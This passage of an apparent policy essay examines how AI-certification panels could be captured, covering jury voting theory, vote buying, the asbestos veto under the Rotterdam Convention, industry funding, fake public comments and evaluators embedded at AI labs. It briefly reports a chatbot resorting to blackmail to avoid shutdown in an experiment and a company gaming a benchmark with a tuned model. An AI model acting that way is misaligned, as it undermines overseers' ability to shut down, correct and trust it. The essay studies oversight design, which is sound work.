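The reasoning also assumes that the other votes are honest. If a developer secretly controls some members, a doubter who defers to colleagues is deferring partly to the developer. Suppose the developer controls ten of the 21 members, and the other 11 vote as they would on an honest panel with the same concern for both errors. The chance of a false approval then rises from 22% to 45%.

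Real panels talk before they vote, so a doubter can explain the worry instead of guessing what everyone else knows. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Jurors who want roughly the same thing can then vote sincerely, and unanimity performs well again. Feddersen was less confident, saying in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that it appears "voting by unanimity rule doesn't promote discussion" as well as some had thought. Members with a stake in the verdict also have a reason to misreport what they know, so Coughlan's argument is weakest for the panels most likely to be captured.

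### The jury experiments

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory with students in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They used a red jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, and a blue jar with the proportions reversed. Each member of a group of three or six privately saw one ball from the same hidden jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote for "red", which stood for conviction.

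A student who saw a blue ball was in the doubter's position, with evidence that was right 70% of the time. The table covers the unanimous groups that voted without a straw poll. The bottom row is calculated from the votes above it, assuming for simplicity that everyone who saw a red ball voted red, as most did.

| | Groups of three | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters voting to convict, in theory | 31% | 65% |
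| Doubters voting to convict, in the experiment | 36% | 48% |
| Wrong convictions, in theory | 14% | 19% |
| Wrong convictions implied by the students' votes | 17% | 7% |

Many students voted against their own evidence, and more did so in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. But in groups of six they did so less often than predicted. Because a wrong conviction needs all six votes, this difference compounds across the group and greatly lowers the chance of one. The theory predicts that larger unanimous groups will convict wrongly more often, but the students' votes imply that they do so less often.

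The experimenters also found fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. For groups of six, the theory predicts the reverse, with wrong conviction rates of 19% under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. Students voting by majority made mistakes that the theory does not account for, and requiring six votes stops a single careless vote from convicting anyone.

As expected, unanimity would have let more of the "guilty" go free. The votes in groups of six imply a rate of about 64%, compared with 26% if everyone had followed their own ball under majority rule. On a panel that certifies AI, these errors would be refusals to certify safe systems.

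Some groups first took a non-binding straw poll, in which most students honestly reported which ball they had seen. This supports Coughlan's view of communication, though nobody in the experiment had a reason to mislead the others. The students also knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, which an AI panel would not. The experiment makes it hard to argue that unanimity causes false approvals among honest members, but it did not test a panel that someone was trying to manipulate.

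### Buying a committee for nothing

A party that cannot change the roster might try to buy votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2000; journal version 2007) shows that buying a committee's votes can cost nothing, even though one would expect bribing 21 people to cost more than bribing one.

In Dal Bó's example, a developer wants to buy a green space that three neighbours own together. Each neighbour would lose an amount θ if the sale went through, and two yes votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each of them slightly more than θ for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and nothing otherwise. Each neighbour then faces these choices:

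| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | No sale, no loss | No sale, no loss |
| One yes, one no | No sale, no loss | Sale, but the payment more than covers the loss |
| Both yes | Sale, loss of θ | Sale, loss of θ |

Voting yes is never worse than voting no and is sometimes better, so all three vote yes. Any one of them could have voted no without stopping the sale, so no single vote was decisive and the developer owes nothing.

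The method works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity, as long as the buyer makes the promise to at least one more member than it needs. A panel of 21 with a two-thirds threshold needs 14 yes votes, so the buyer must make the promise to at least 15 members. If approval must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, and the buyer has to pay all 21.

A unanimity rule protects against this method when a party wants an approval, but not when it wants a refusal. A refusal takes only one no vote, so the party can promise each of two members a payment for casting the only no vote. If both vote no, it owes neither of them anything.

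Secret ballots defeat these promises because the buyer can't tell whose vote was decisive. The buyer can still offer members a payment if the panel approves. Dal Bó calculates that under simple majority rule this costs slightly more than θ for each vote in a bare majority, or about 11θ for a panel of 21. A buyer offering a flat price for each yes vote would pay about the same with public ballots, so secrecy hurts only a buyer who would otherwise have tied payments to decisive votes.

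Publishing the tally without the names removes some of this protection. Dal Bó proves that payments based on the tally cannot capture a three-member committee for free. Some schemes come close to this with larger committees, but every member would have to know all the offers and work through a complicated game.

The votes can be bought for free only if members don't mind voting against their own judgement when their vote makes no difference. Most scientists would mind, especially if their votes were public. Dal Bó accounts for this by adding a second loss, η, which a member suffers for voting the wrong way in public. The price of three votes is then the smaller of 3η and 2(η + θ). Under a secret ballot, the public can blame only the committee as a whole for a bad decision, and the price is 2(η + θ).

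If both costs are 1, buying the committee costs 3 with public votes and 4 with secret ones, so secrecy is safer. If η is 4 and θ is 1, it costs 10 either way, and public voting is better because people can see who voted badly and replace them. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from individual accountability is "strong and well advised". Members who answer to a government with a stake in the verdict face strong pressure that may be badly advised. Dal Bó uses this reasoning to explain why the European Central Bank, whose board members come from different countries, keeps its votes secret.

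Supermajority rules help if some members cannot be bought. Suppose seven of the 21 are incorruptible and will vote no on a dangerous system. Approval by two-thirds then requires the votes of all 14 others, so each is decisive and the buyer has to pay them all. A buyer who wants a safe system refused needs only eight of the 14 and can still get their votes for nothing by making promises to nine.

Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity after they have heard the offers. If any one member can demand the switch, the buyer has to compensate everybody. But this defence against bought approvals also gives every member a veto, which makes it easy to block an approval.

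Later work shows that such elaborate promises are unnecessary. *Buying voters* (2024) gives an example in which three committee members vote on a proposal that needs two votes to pass. If it passes, each member loses a private amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Bribing only two members would cost 2 in total to be certain of success, because each would know that the other's vote was not enough. Bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/9, because each member expects the proposal to pass regardless and accepts a smaller bribe.

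*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of the same paper, compares this with the methods of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted of jury tampering in 1964. Testimony from his associate Edward Partin suggests that Hoffa tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the panel. On an expert panel, rumours that approval was certain could have the same effect. This manufactured consensus, aimed at the members themselves, would lower the price of each remaining vote.

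A company can offer grants or consultancies instead of cash, as Philip Morris did when it invited members of the Institute of Medicine committee to apply for research money. It would be hard to discover whether anyone has made such offers conditional on a decisive vote, because a successful scheme leaves no payment to trace.

### Twenty years of objections to listing asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, is a real-world example of a veto. Member countries agree not to export the chemicals on its list without the importing country's informed consent. A scientific body, the Chemical Review Committee, recommends chemicals for the list, but adding one requires a consensus of the 167 members, so one objection can block a listing.

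The World Health Organization says that chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, but builders in many poorer countries still use it in roofing and pipes. The committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the member states agreed that it met all the criteria, but they have not listed it. It has been on the agenda for 20 years, longer than any other chemical the committee has proposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 May 2025* (2025).

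The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). By 2017 Canada was no longer among them. *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*, a statement from the global union federation IndustriALL, names India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. In *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), a group of unions that supports the asbestos industry thanked ten countries for their "consolidated position" and called chrysotile "the safest commercial fibre".

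A veto needs only one objector, and having several makes it harder to overturn. Campaigners gain nothing by winning over one country while another still objects, and each objector can tell itself that its own vote makes no difference.

In 2023, after members of the Rotterdam Convention had listed only one of the seven chemicals before them, some proposed a way round the veto. A three-quarters majority could have put a blocked chemical on a new list, which would have applied only to countries that had accepted the change, according to a brochure from the convention (2023). But amending the treaty also required a three-quarters majority, and the proposal fell seven votes short in a secret ballot, with 92 of 132 countries (70%) in favour, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*.

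The same campaign group counts only six countries that objected to listing chrysotile that year, so most of the 40 that did not support the reform had not objected to the listing. Some may have wanted to keep a veto for a pesticide their farmers use. Countries had to object to the chrysotile listing in open session, but the vote on the reform was by secret ballot, which hid who had defeated it.

The deadlock continued at the most recent meeting, in May 2025, when six countries opposed listing chrysotile and members deferred the decision again, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Members listed two pesticides and deferred eight chemicals in all. Kazakhstan proposed, then withdrew, a rule allowing members to close and remove any item still unsettled after three ordinary meetings. The rule would have let a country permanently end consideration of an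 item by objecting three times. The next meeting is in 2027, according to EnviroNews Nigeria.

The 2025 meeting also showed that a veto can keep nominees off the roster. Two countries blocked Central and Eastern Europe's nominations to the treaty's expert bodies, including the Chemical Review Committee. The region then held its own vote, and for that committee it strongly favoured candidates from the Czech Republic, Serbia and North Macedonia. Russia objected that the group had never agreed to vote. The full meeting lacked a quorum to settle the dispute, so it received no nominations from the region.

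Listing does not ban a chemical, but several objecting countries told the 2025 meeting that it works like a ban, because it raises farmers' costs and private certifiers treat listed pesticides as forbidden. Supporters replied that a study had found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade, according to a draft report from the Rotterdam Convention (2025). Brazil complained that the committee relied on national decisions that "clearly lack in quality", and if that is right, a veto sometimes stops a bad recommendation. That argument is weak for chrysotile, since the countries themselves agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also notes that almost all the chemicals still waiting to be listed are held up by countries that produce them.

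A veto over approval would make an AI panel more likely to refuse. The veto in the Rotterdam Convention has the opposite effect because countries vote on whether to add a warning, and trade continues without one if they fail to agree. An AI treaty that required consensus to declare a system dangerous would likewise protect whoever wanted to release it. To prevent false approvals, drafters have to apply the veto to the decision to proceed.

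### The cheapest attack under each rule

The table compares attacks on a 21-member panel that votes on whether to approve a system, when ballots are public and members believe the offers they receive.

| Rule | Cheapest route to false approval | Cheapest route to false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Unpaid promises to 12 members | Unpaid promises to 12 members |
| Two thirds | Unpaid promises to 15 members | Unpaid promises to 9 members |
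| Two thirds, with a veto for one named member | Payment to the veto holder and promises to 14 others | Control of the veto holder |
| Unanimity | Removal of every doubter, or payment to all 21 members | Control of any one member |

Secret ballots would replace the unpaid promises with real payments, which auditors have some chance of finding. They would do little to stop one bribed member from blocking approval under unanimity, because a member paid to vote no looks the same as one who honestly sees a danger. Requiring written reasons for a no vote would help others judge it, but a bribed member can usually find a respectable reason because AI safety is so unsettled.

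Attacks on the roster are easier to see. Dismissing nine doubters leaves a public record and gives nine people a reason to complain. Adding members to a panel attracts less attention, since an official can present it as broadening the panel's expertise. Adding two doubters to a panel about to approve a system might even look cautious.

Raising the number of votes required for approval makes false approvals harder to arrange and more likely to be noticed, but it makes false refusals easier to arrange and hide. A regulator might reasonably accept that tradeoff if it thinks a false approval could be catastrophic and a false refusal would cause a delay of a few months. It would need a way to review refusals, such as a new panel drawn by lot, but a review would also give the developer a second chance to win approval for a dangerous system.

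Public exposure also works only if someone has the power to act on it. The countries that object to listing asbestos do so in front of the other delegations, and reporters have published their names for years, but no other country can overrule them.

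## Observed influence on the AI safety debate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and said the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Within weeks, critics were calling people who warn about AI a paid influence campaign, and some of those people were making much the same accusation against the critics.

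Both sides have funding, and some of it is easy to trace. It is harder to tell whether the money has changed what experts appear to believe. The evidence is much weaker than for tobacco or medicine, and consists mostly of affiliation lists, news reports and analyses by people who had already taken a side.

### Calls for more evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. In the text published by Stanford RegLab, they wrote that passing significant laws without clearly understanding the risks "may lead to more negative consequences than positive outcomes". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence and science when he vetoed a bill on advanced AI that year.

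Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the tobacco and oil industries used the same language to delay regulation. They print three passages with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess the industry. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the California bill. The passages sound alike, but this is weak evidence of influence, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is thin will say so in much the same words as someone with a product to protect.

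Casper and colleagues have firmer evidence about disclosure. Five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. Casper and colleagues call these ties "conveniently hidden", which implies an intent they do not demonstrate. In October 2024 the 17 added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views, but they still did not name the companies.

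By July 2025 the same 17 people and three others had gone further. They listed ties to Meta, Nvidia, Databricks and other firms, and acknowledged that people had at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They also wanted governments to make large AI companies publish more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers from legal action for testing AI systems. Anyone seeking delay would be unlikely to ask for these measures. Casper and colleagues ask for similar ones and thank two of the 17, Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

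People still disagree about how much to do while evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues argue that missing evidence may justify delaying restrictions on what developers can do with AI, but not delaying requirements for model registration, incident reports or whistleblower protection, because those rules would produce the evidence. This is a good argument whether or not any company influenced the other side. The episode is only a minor case of manufactured doubt, though, because most of the 17 were prominent academics who would have had an audience anyway.

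### Company money in AI research

The figures people cite most often are from 2020, when Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding and past jobs of computer scientists at a handful of prestigious universities. According to *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), they found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of those in ethics had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one. The figures predate the present AI boom, and an old fellowship counts the same as a current salary. They show how hard it would be to fill a panel with people who have never had such ties, but not that the ties changed anyone's conclusions.

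In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how AI companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These answers are informed impressions rather than measurements of influence.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes particular cases, most of them about social media. Many of the methods, including selective publication and industrial selection, are also in the propagandist model, which Cailin O'Connor worked on too. The main AI case is that of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after refusing to retract work on the problems of large language models, though Google called it a resignation.

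In one of the social media cases, Meta and a group of academics studied how Facebook affected the 2020 US election. The case matters for AI because the researchers had taken the usual precautions, including registering their plans beforehand. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and compare this to fitting air filters in factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. They say reviewers and editors did not know about the measures when they accepted the work.

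An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a more cautious version of a system than the one it plans to sell. Such a switch may already have happened in tests of ability. Hiscott cites reports that Meta quietly entered a specially tuned model in a public benchmark, a standardized test for comparing AI models, and released a different one. Registering an evaluation in advance would not reveal the switch, so a regulator would have to check that the tested and released systems were the same.

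Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found different statistical standards for good news and bad. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1. In the election study, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. The team adjusted for the number of comparisons it had made, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and reported no significant effect. The adjustment was good practice, but the result would still have been accepted under the looser standard from the well-being study.

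They are less convincing on how often researchers hide their funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge the company's money. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of concealment, because they compare people with papers and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. The team did find individual academics who had failed to declare company funding, but it blames lax habits in the field more than dishonesty.

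### Counting capture in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count instances of regulatory capture across the whole industry. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies capture regulation, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

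The totals depend heavily on where the articles came from. The team drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The articles in that collection were chosen because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act.

| Share of articles reporting it | Researchers' own collection (25) | Reuters (75) |
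|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| People moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The figures for lobbying in the first and second columns differ by a factor of more than ten, so the first is not a reliable measure of its prevalence. Even the Reuters column does not estimate how common these things are in the world, because the team searched for stories about AI policy and kept those with words such as "antitrust", "regulation" or a company's name in the title, and reporters had already chosen what to cover.

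The count also depends on who reads the articles. Two team members read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved their differences by discussion, which is normal, but another pair might have reached a different total.

Some instances are acts that anyone can check, such as the ten cases in which someone had moved between public office and the industry. In four of these, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. Other instances are only arguments, such as an executive's claim that regulation stifles innovation, which could be wrong, or both right and self-interested. The list has no entry for a charity that pays people to warn about AI, so the method could not have found influence in that direction. Birhane and colleagues, who declare funding from several foundations, say they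 did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

### Election money and the September backlash

Political spending leaves better records than influence on research. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg have backed super PACs, American committees that can spend without limit on elections, with tens of millions of dollars pledged to promote policies the industry likes. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has started another, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). This money is aimed at voters and politicians, but it could still affect a safety verdict because politicians appoint panels and write the rules for who may sit on them.

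After Coxon's resignation, the argument turned to who was paying whom. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X that attacked safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine types of attack, such as calling the advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon's post. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the industry's political committees, to Andreessen Horowitz or to the White House. President Trump also wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

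Johnston sympathizes with the people under attack but concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI, and that these groups deserve scepticism too. Johnston also acknowledges that some of the heaviest posting in the attacks came from commentators with no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who regard the warnings as company hype.

The data fit both a coordinated campaign and a crowd of like-minded people reacting to the same news. A post that had reached 173 million views by late September would have provoked a reaction regardless of who was paying. Johnston searched for accounts already making these attacks, so the sample can't show how large a part they played in the whole debate. It does show that many of the loudest voices had an interest in the outcome. Proving coordination would take a document like the petroleum institute's 1998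 plan, in which the participants wrote down what they intended to do.

### Money for warnings

Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on groups that urge elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The grants paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This closely resembles industrial selection. However sincere the recipients are, fewer of them would be in positions where a government looks for advice if they had not received the money.

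More recently, safety groups have begun to pay for public attention. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, required the creators it supported to devote 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society.

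Sponsored creators do not always share their sponsors' opinions. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI paid for, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. The fellowship's condition also covered subjects such as jobs. But creators have their own reasons to choose the most frightening material. Few people watched Drew Spartz's video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz then found another detail deep in the company's paper. The detail was genuine, as in much selective sharing. He changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title and got 10 million views.

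None of this is much evidence about expert opinion, since YouTube views don't measure what experts think. It is more relevant to public buy-in, the other condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. If paid videos can create alarm, they can presumably create reassurance too, and AI companies could afford many more of them.

The donors' interests are also mixed. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential funders, were early investors in Anthropic. Someone who suspects a conspiracy can take this as proof that the warnings serve a company. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, worries instead that many people in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. On a certification panel, people like that might be too ready to approve.

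### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Several critics think that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts these companies' executives, who draw attention to a future harm, with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel and asked for more research on a present one. In early 2023 politicians were working on discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Then Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development, which none of the executives who signed observed. That May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction, and by September the president of the European Commission was repeating its words and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

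Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that this belief benefits AI companies through publicity that impresses investors. Hiscott mentions that executives may also present themselves as the only people able to manage the danger and so gain influence over their own regulation.

Kayser-Bril relies on timing and on who gained. He cites no internal document and guesses that the executives probably noticed that the message worked and kept repeating it. This is reasonable, but the tobacco case rests on memos in which company staff described their own strategy. The timing also has other explanations. ChatGPT had come out a few months before the 2023 statements and had surprised many people with no financial stake in AI. The campaign for a pause also came from the Future of Life Institute, which is not an AI company.

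Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all such stories are "clearly false". Alexander is an interested party, having worked with Kokotajlo on a well-known forecast of how AI might go wrong, but offers evidence that anyone can check.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a debate whose transcript is dated October 2013, before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He could not have invented this belief to protect a company founded years later, so the date is strong evidence that he was sincere. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he wanted AI organizations to cooperate on safety. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. According to the adviser, Brockman kept asking how it would help OpenAI raise money.

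Alexander's other evidence is about people outside the companies. Hinton left Google and Bengio turned to activism, both in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked or gave up large amounts of stock by leaving their companies. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

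The survey is the best evidence here about what the field believes, because respondents did not have to sign a petition to be included. It undermines the idea that company executives invented the fear and nobody else holds it. It is weaker support for Alexander's larger claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as people in the companies, because the overall figures don't compare the two groups. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received grants from Moskovitz's foundation, and Barnes and Bero's reviews are a reason to want an unconnected group to repeat it.

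Reports of expert opinion can also sound more contradictory than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". A researcher could agree with that and still say in a survey that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe eventually. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave a chance of at least 10%. A year later, more than half did, but differences in wording could account for some of the gap. A law that made certification depend on a count of experts would have the same problem.

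Kayser-Bril and Alexander are partly arguing about different things. Alexander shows that the fear is older than the companies and extends well beyond them. The companies may still have made it more prominent, and politicians may have spent less time on discrimination and deepfakes as a result.

The companies have also taken conflicting positions. Johnston notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all endorsed some way of "pacing" the most advanced AI. Yet super PACs with backing from OpenAI and Meta attack safety advocates as "doomers". If OpenAI had a single plan to profit from fear, it would be strange for people connected with it to fund a campaign against those who voice that fear. It seems more likely that different people at the company want different things, or that they want credit for caution without the regulation.

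### Fake crowds and automated critics

The largest known fabrication of agreement in American rulemaking concerned internet regulation, not AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. The marketing firms it hired to collect comments invented them and attached real people's names. The investigators found no proof that the broadband companies knew. A college student had used software to submit another 7.7 million opposing repeal.

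The commission repealed the rules that December, as its chairman had proposed before the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably did not change the outcome. But they made the record useless as a measure of public opinion. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same few sentences.

Language models remove that weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. The model wrote far less well than later ones, but people who tried to tell its comments from human ones still did no better than chance.

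A panel that polls named experts has some protection against faked responses because it can phone the experts to check. An agency that invited public comments to find out whether people had accepted superintelligence would have almost no protection, and companies and campaigners would both have a reason to flood it with fake comments.

Automation can also help people attack real evidence. Noor (2025), in *Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts About The Dangers*, reported that Tony Cox, a risk analyst backed by the chemical lobby, is building an AI tool to search published studies for places where researchers mistake correlation for causation. Cox has worked for Philip Morris and the American Petroleum Institute, which he allowed to "copy edit" his findings. He says that the edit was small and that he has also had public funding. The plan is well documented because emails describing the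 tool were released through freedom of information requests, but there is little documentation of its effects.

Fisher made the same objection to the smoking studies by hand, and some of the tool's criticisms will surely be correct. The danger is selective use. Almost every study of pollution in human populations relies partly on correlation, as the smoking studies did. If someone runs the tool only on studies that find harm, it will produce thousands of individually fair objections to one side and none to the other. An AI developer could likewise use a model to find a flaw in every test its system had failed, while an opponent did the same for every test the system had passed. A panel could at least require anyone who submits automated criticism to run it on all the evidence.

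### What reaches regulators

If AI companies were overwhelming regulators with favourable research, the comments they send should show it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from US federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments, dropped the very short ones and those from mass campaigns, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. The table compares each kind of commenter with businesses, adjusting for comment length.

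| Commenter | All sources cited, compared with a business | Research articles cited, compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | About the same |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, and more than half of their citations were to websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't gain an information advantage through public comments alone. They also think these citation habits contradict the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That is a little unfair, since the businesses that commented may not be the ones that called for evidence.

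They also suggest that civil society groups, which cite a wide range of sources, act as "honest brokers" who keep several options open. The data can't support this, because the study counted citations without checking how commenters used them. A skilled piece of selective sharing, like the tobacco industry's 1954 booklet, could also cite a wide range of sources.

More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited their own organization's work at least once, and businesses did so about as often as anyone else. But 38 commenters accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55 each, while the other self-citers averaged roughly four. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An official who read the whole file might think that many separate sources supported a point when a few organizations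 had supplied much of the material. A regulator could correct for this fairly easily by listing beside each claim the number of independent groups that had produced the evidence for it.

The study leaves out private meetings and other channels where companies are probably strongest. It also removes duplicates, which excludes organized campaigns such as the nearly identical letters from artists and small business owners objecting to AI companies' use of their work. Real people may well have signed those letters, but a filter for similar wording would remove them and let through a thousand fake letters that a language model had phrased differently.

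Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any of the evidence changed an official's mind, because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules. None of the other work has traced the effect of funding or selection through to a formal verdict on whether an AI system was safe. That would require a body that regularly issues such verdicts, publishes its reasons and records who paid for the evidence it used.

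## Current and proposed bodies for judging AI: where each could be captured

The closest things to such a body are a few arrangements under which outsiders examine AI companies' systems and report what they find. Most are only months old, and none certifies anything. But a legislature in a hurry might turn one into a certifier, and its existing terms would then affect how easily someone could capture it. The most important terms are who picks the judges, who pays them, what they may see, who can edit or delay the report, and what happens if the judges disagree.

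### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. In the announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that evaluators should neither hold equity in a company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. A month later OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models.

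Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for any of the four. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic, as described by the company and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the judges | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
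| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What they may see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Who can edit the report | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls in them | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
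| If they disagree | METR publishes its own assessment | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, then to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI's protocol also provides for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may also say whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will give the oversight committee an unredacted version of its report. The German laboratory that Philip Morris bought had no such rights, and nobody outside the company could tell that more than a hundred studies were missing.

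METR had a similar right to disclose redactions, and soon used it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which began in August, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

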